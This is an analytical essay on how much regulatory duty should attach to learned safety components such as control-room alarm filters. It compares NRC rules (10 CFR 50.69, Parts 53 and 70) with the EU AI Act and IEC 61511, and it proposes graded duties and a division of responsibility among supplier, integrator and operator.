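The 2003 blackout supports the claim that people can depend on an unlabelled component, because FirstEnergy's operators relied on alarm software that the company treated as ordinary. But a label can change how much people depend on a component. Staff may trust a detector more once it has a certificate, and a sign saying "do not rely on this alarm" may lead some of them to check for themselves. The argument only requires that the label alone does not determine how much people depend on the component, which seems hard to deny.

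The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise that the duties do more good than harm, which might be false if the dependence is slight or the duties are very expensive. This premise is the weakest point in the argument and a good reason to match the duties to the amount of dependence.

### Label and significance in 10 CFR 50.69

US reactor rules traditionally attach most duties to the label "safety-related", which covers equipment needed to defend against design-basis accidents. In 2004 the NRC added 10 CFR 50.69, a voluntary alternative that keeps this label but also classifies equipment by whether it performs a safety-significant function. eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* defines this as a function whose loss or degradation could significantly affect risk, safety margins or defence in depth (several independent layers of protection).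 Together, the two classifications produce four risk-informed safety classes (RISC).

| Class | Label | Significance | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISC-1 | Safety-related | High | Existing requirements remain. The operator must also keep performance in line with what the classification assumed, monitor it, and report anything that did or would prevent the function |
| RISC-2 | Not safety-related | High | The same added duties, on top of the usually lighter requirements for equipment without the label |
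| RISC-3 | Safety-related | Low | The operator may drop many special requirements, including the nuclear quality assurance programme, but must inspect, test and correct faults |
| RISC-4 | Not safety-related | Low | The operator may drop the same requirements where they applied, and has no specific treatment duties |

For all four classes, the operator must review operating experience and changes to the plant at least once every two refuelling outages, and update the classification where necessary.

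A learned alarm filter in a reactor control room could belong in RISC-2. If the risk analysis assumes that the filter hides at most 1% of genuine alarms, the operator would need testing and maintenance that support that figure. If the filter did worse, the operator would have to adjust the classification or the treatment.

The operator must classify whole systems, so it cannot select only the parts it hopes to downgrade. A panel with expertise in risk assessment, safety analysis, plant operation, design engineering and system engineering makes the decisions. Nobody on the panel has to understand machine learning, which would be a serious gap if the system contained a trained model.

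The rule's main weakness is that it is voluntary, so an operator can avoid the added duties for RISC-2 equipment by not adopting it. Part 53 removes that choice for plants licensed under it. eCFR's *Safety categorization and special treatments* makes "Non-Safety-Related but Safety-Significant" a compulsory category, which covers equipment "relied on" for defence in depth or for functions that matter to risk. Operators must also account for the human actions needed to prevent or limit an accident, so they would have to consider an alarm together with the response it is meant to prompt.

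### The case for restraint

The EU's 2026 narrowing of the term "safety component" is the main recent example of restraint in imposing duties. The European Parliament and Council report in the recitals that delays in technical standards and national arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also want to avoid duplicate duties where a sector's own law protects people equally well, and to ease the burden on smaller companies. According to Recital 7, the old definition was too unclear for providers to apply and risked classifying too many systems as high-risk.

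Most of these reasons do not support a narrower scope. Late standards justify a delay, which the amendment grants. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new fixed dates do not depend on when the standards appear. Duplication justifies merging two sets of duties for the same component. Only recital 7 is about scope, and it does not estimate how many systems the old definition wrongly covered. It also says that the term should cover systems "which could have an adverse impact" on health and safety, which is a test of effect. That test fits well with basing duties on dependence, but letting the provider determine the purpose fits less well.

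The demand for certainty is stronger. A supplier has to settle its design, price and documents long before a sale, and a wrong guess about its legal status can lead to a fine. Two competent assessors may disagree about whether a plant relies on a filter, while a list of product types would give both the same answer. This is a good reason to keep legal labels for suppliers. Operators need them less because they already have the safety argument. They can also get certainty from an approved procedure. Under 50.69, the NRC approves an operator's classification method, and the operator then applies it to its equipment. But the method requires a peer-reviewed risk model, which a small factory could not afford.

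Suppliers can also object that they cannot know every use of their products. If a camera maker were responsible for everything that ten thousand customers do with its images, it might forbid every safety use or leave the market. This is a reason to give most of the duties to the operator, because the operator creates the dependence when it writes its safety argument or changes its staffing. The supplier can still disclose how its product performs and fails without knowing any particular customer.

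### Removal and overload

Heavy duties may lead a company to remove a helpful monitor or never install one. Suppose a sawmill has 0.02 fires a year, a rate its safety argument accepts, and a learned camera would prevent half of them. At $5,000 a year, the camera costs $500,000 per fire prevented. If assurance raises the price to $50,000 a year, that becomes $5 million. A mill that loses $1 million in a fire would buy the camera at $5,000 a year but not at $50,000, and would have twice as many fires without it.

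The duties should not apply here, because the mill does not rely on the camera. The mill's safety argument holds without the camera, and the camera's errors cannot disable anything else. The mill only needs to explain this in writing. If it later ends its night patrols because the camera works well, it will then rely on the camera, and the cost of assurance should be weighed against the wages saved.

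Filters are a harder case because a plant can rely on a filter that makes the plant safer overall. If no simple written rule can limit what a filter hides, some useful filters will probably not be installed. This is a drawback of basing duties on reliance, and nobody seems to have measured it.

The burden can also come from labels, as it did at the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant. According to the NRC, the plant won approval in 1997 to reduce quality assurance for safety-related equipment of low significance. It gained less than it had hoped, because a replacement part still had to meet separate rules on earthquakes, environmental conditions and pressure equipment. In 1999 the plant asked for an exemption from many of these rules, and the NRC approved it in 2001. That experience was a principal reason the NRC wrote 50.69.

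A long list of relied-on components may also leave reviewers too little time for each one. Suppose a plant's reviewers have 1,000 working days a year. With 50 components on the list, each gets 20 days, but with 500, each gets only two. Regulators also have limited staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports unusually high staff losses at the NRC and a budget proposal to cut nearly 200 more jobs.

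Grading solves much of this problem. If 450 of the 500 components need only half a day each, the other 50 can still get more than 15 days each. NRC takes a similar approach to inspections under 50.69, concentrating on whether operators classify equipment correctly and how they treat the two significant classes. Under an inspection procedure from NRC (2021), inspectors are to verify that operators monitor those classes and act on the results.

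Grading creates a risk that an operator will rank something too low. When NRC staff audited 14 proposed ranking criteria, they found that the criteria would have assigned low significance to areas of a plant where flooding would have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage. That ranking would have allowed repairs with materials whose failure probability was unknown.

Ranking components by risk can lead to circular reasoning. Suppose a pipe bursts less than once in 1,000 years, and a burst has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging the core. The pipe then contributes less than one case of core damage in a million years, which looks negligible. But the pipe may burst so rarely because of the quality rules that a low ranking would remove. If cheaper repairs made bursts ten times as frequent, the risk would rise tenfold. A plant could make the same mistake with a learned filter if it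 stopped testing the filter because past tests had gone well.

### The AI Act's duties and Part 70's management measures

National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* reports that Articles 8 to 27 of the AI Act contain the strictest duties for high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendment left the core requirements unchanged. Article 72 adds a duty to monitor systems after sale. Part 70, the US rule for nuclear fuel plants, relies on an integrated safety analysis and upkeep duties called management measures. The table pairs the main duties from the two sets of rules, although they often match only loosely.

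| AI Act | Main duty | Closest counterpart in Part 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life and test against limits set in advance | Integrated safety analysis |
| Article 10 | Use relevant and representative data for training and testing | None |
| Article 11 | Keep technical documentation up to date | Process safety information, configuration management |
| Article 12 | Enable the system to log events automatically | Records management |
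| Article 13 | Tell users how accurate the system is and where its limits lie | Procedures, in part |
| Article 14 | Enable people to oversee the system and override it | Training and qualifications, in part |
| Article 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Keeping items available and reliable |
| Article 17 | Run a quality management system | Audits and other quality assurance |
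| Article 26 | Use the system as instructed, assign competent people to oversee it, and monitor it | Procedures, training, maintenance |
| Article 72 | Collect and analyse performance data after sale | Audits, incident investigations |

Article 26 applies to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. The other articles apply mainly to the provider. Under Part 70, the plant has all the duties.

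Part 70 also adjusts its duties to the degree of reliance. The eCFR's *Safety program and integrated safety analysis* allows a plant to grade its measures by how much each control reduces risk. The AI Act applies the same list of duties to every high-risk system. Several of its articles require only what is "appropriate", but a monitor that halves a risk faces broadly the same duties as one that reduces it a hundredfold.

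Part 70 requires the plant to write down the assumptions and conditions under which it relies on each item. For an alarm filter, these might include the number of operators on shift and the type of gas detector. The AI Act's nearest equivalent is the intended purpose, which the supplier specifies without knowing the plant's staffing.

The plant must also record each failure when it is discovered, including the cause, the safety function affected, the corrective action and how long the item was out of action. That duration is difficult to establish for learned components. If a filter passes its tests on 1 March and fails them on 1 April, the plant knows only that the problem may have lasted up to a month, so frequent tests also make the records more useful.

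The AI Act has stronger requirements for data and logs than Part 70. Part 70 requires the safety analysis team to have experience in nuclear criticality, radiation, fire and chemical safety, but not in software. A fuel plant that used a learned monitor would therefore benefit from following Article 10 of the Act, which covers data governance.

In June 2026, the NRC proposed reducing the burden of Part 70. The main changes described in Nuclear News' *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026) concern construction, licensing and physical protection. The article does not mention management measures.

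### Duties graded by reliance

The next table combines these ideas into a minimum set of duties. "R" marks an entry based on an existing rule or standard, and "I" marks an inference from the argument and the evidence on testing and upkeep. An R does not mean the rule applies everywhere. For example, the gas plant does not have to follow nuclear regulations.

| Reliance | Minimum evidence | Upkeep | Change control | Independent review |
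|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Written reasons for the classification (R) | None for safety (R) | Repeat the reliance test if use or staffing changes (I) | None (I) |
| Can defeat a safeguard | Tests showing that its errors leave the safeguard's claimed figure intact (I) | Monitor performance and correct shortfalls (R) | Record changes that might affect the safeguard, including temporary ones (R) | Someone outside the project checks which safeguards it can affect (I) |
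| Credited with a factor of up to 10 | Reliability analysis or performance data for the claimed factor (R) | Maintenance, training and failure records (R), and regular test events (I) | Full retest after retraining or a change of sensor (I) | People who did not develop it run the final test (I) |
| Credited with more than 10 | Development to a functional safety standard (R), and enough test demands to support the claim (I) | The same, plus continuous checks that conditions match those tested (I) | No new version in service before it passes every test (I) | Independent functional safety assessment (R) |

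The R entries in the top row and the monitoring entry in the second come from 50.69. The entries on recording changes, maintenance, training and failure records come from Part 70. The evidence requirements for credited components come from IEC 61511. Both IEC 61511 and IEC 61508 call for independent assessment.

The second row is enough only if the safeguard that the component can defeat is credited with only a modest risk reduction. Suppose a conventional shutdown system fails once in 1,000 demands, and a learned gate in front of it wrongly blocks 1% of genuine shutdown commands. Together they fail in about 1.1% of demands, so the risk reduction factor falls from 1,000 to about 91. For a combined factor of 500, the gate could wrongly block only about one genuine command in 1,000, and to show this the plant would need 2,995 test demands without a failure. A component that can defeat a strong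 safeguard therefore belongs in the bottom row, unless something simple limits the damage, such as a hard-wired connection that bypasses the gate.

The gas plant's filter starts in the second row. If the plant claimed the factor of 10.3 that quieter screens might allow, the filter would move to the bottom row. Claiming exactly 10 would put it in the third row instead, which would save a great deal of work while giving up very little credit.

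### Supplier, integrator and operator

These duties are often too much for one company. A reasonable division, which is an inference and not current law, would be:

- *The supplier* states what the component is for, the conditions in which it tested the component, and the error rates and known weaknesses it found. It announces updates before they take effect and warns customers about failures that others have reported.
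- *The integrator*, the company that builds the component into a plant or product, works out where a wrong output would lead. It looks for shared sensors and models, sets the thresholds and tests the complete path to the protective action.
- *The operator* decides how much credit to claim. It also provides the staff and regular tests, controls bypasses, records failures and reports them to the supplier.

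The operator should have the final responsibility, because only the operator knows its current staffing and safety argument and can stop the equipment. A small operator may not be able to judge a neural network, but it can hire someone who can. If the supplier refuses to disclose how the component fails, the operator can claim no credit for it in the safety argument and must design the system to allow for the component being wrong without any warning. This makes the component worth less to the operator, which gives the supplier a reason to disclose the information.

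The AI Act partly supports this division. Under Article 25, the manufacturer of some products counts as the provider of a high-risk safety component sold under the manufacturer's name. The article also requires a written agreement that the suppliers of a high-risk system's parts will give its provider the necessary information and technical access. A plant that buys a filter that the Act's high-risk rules don't cover would have to negotiate similar terms itself.

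US reactor operators may soon have more responsibility for their suppliers. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes a proposed alternative to the current quality assurance rules that would grade the requirements and, where appropriate, end NRC oversight of suppliers. Ending that oversight may be reasonable for a pump, which the buyer can take apart, but it is riskier for a trained model because the buyer usually can't see the training data or how the supplier chose between versions.

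Each company also has to divide the work internally. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers a model. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers must assign four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A plant could similarly name an owner for each component it relies on and make someone else responsible for assurance. The owner should know how operators use the component's output, which FirstEnergy's IT staff apparently did not.

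### When to classify a component again

A classification is valid only while the facts behind it stay the same. The operator should repeat it when:

- the safety case starts to use a figure that staff measured with the component running
- someone removes or weakens another safeguard, or inspects it less often
- the output reaches new people or equipment, or a procedure begins to mention it
- the safeguard that the component can affect has to act more often, or receives more credit
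- a supplier's update gives two components the same underlying model
- an incident or test shows an error that the original analysis treated as impossible
- staff can no longer do the job adequately with the component switched off.

Some of these changes happen gradually, so the operator also needs a fixed review date. The interval in 50.69 is two refuelling outages, which can be about four years. One year seems more sensible for a learned component, because staffing, habits and software can change within a year.

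A drill can reveal whether staff have come to depend on a component, but paperwork will not. The gas plant could switch off its filter during a drill and include ten test leak alarms among the usual nuisance alarms. Operators who still act on 90% of leak alarms would miss one of the ten on average, while those who now act on only 60% would miss four.
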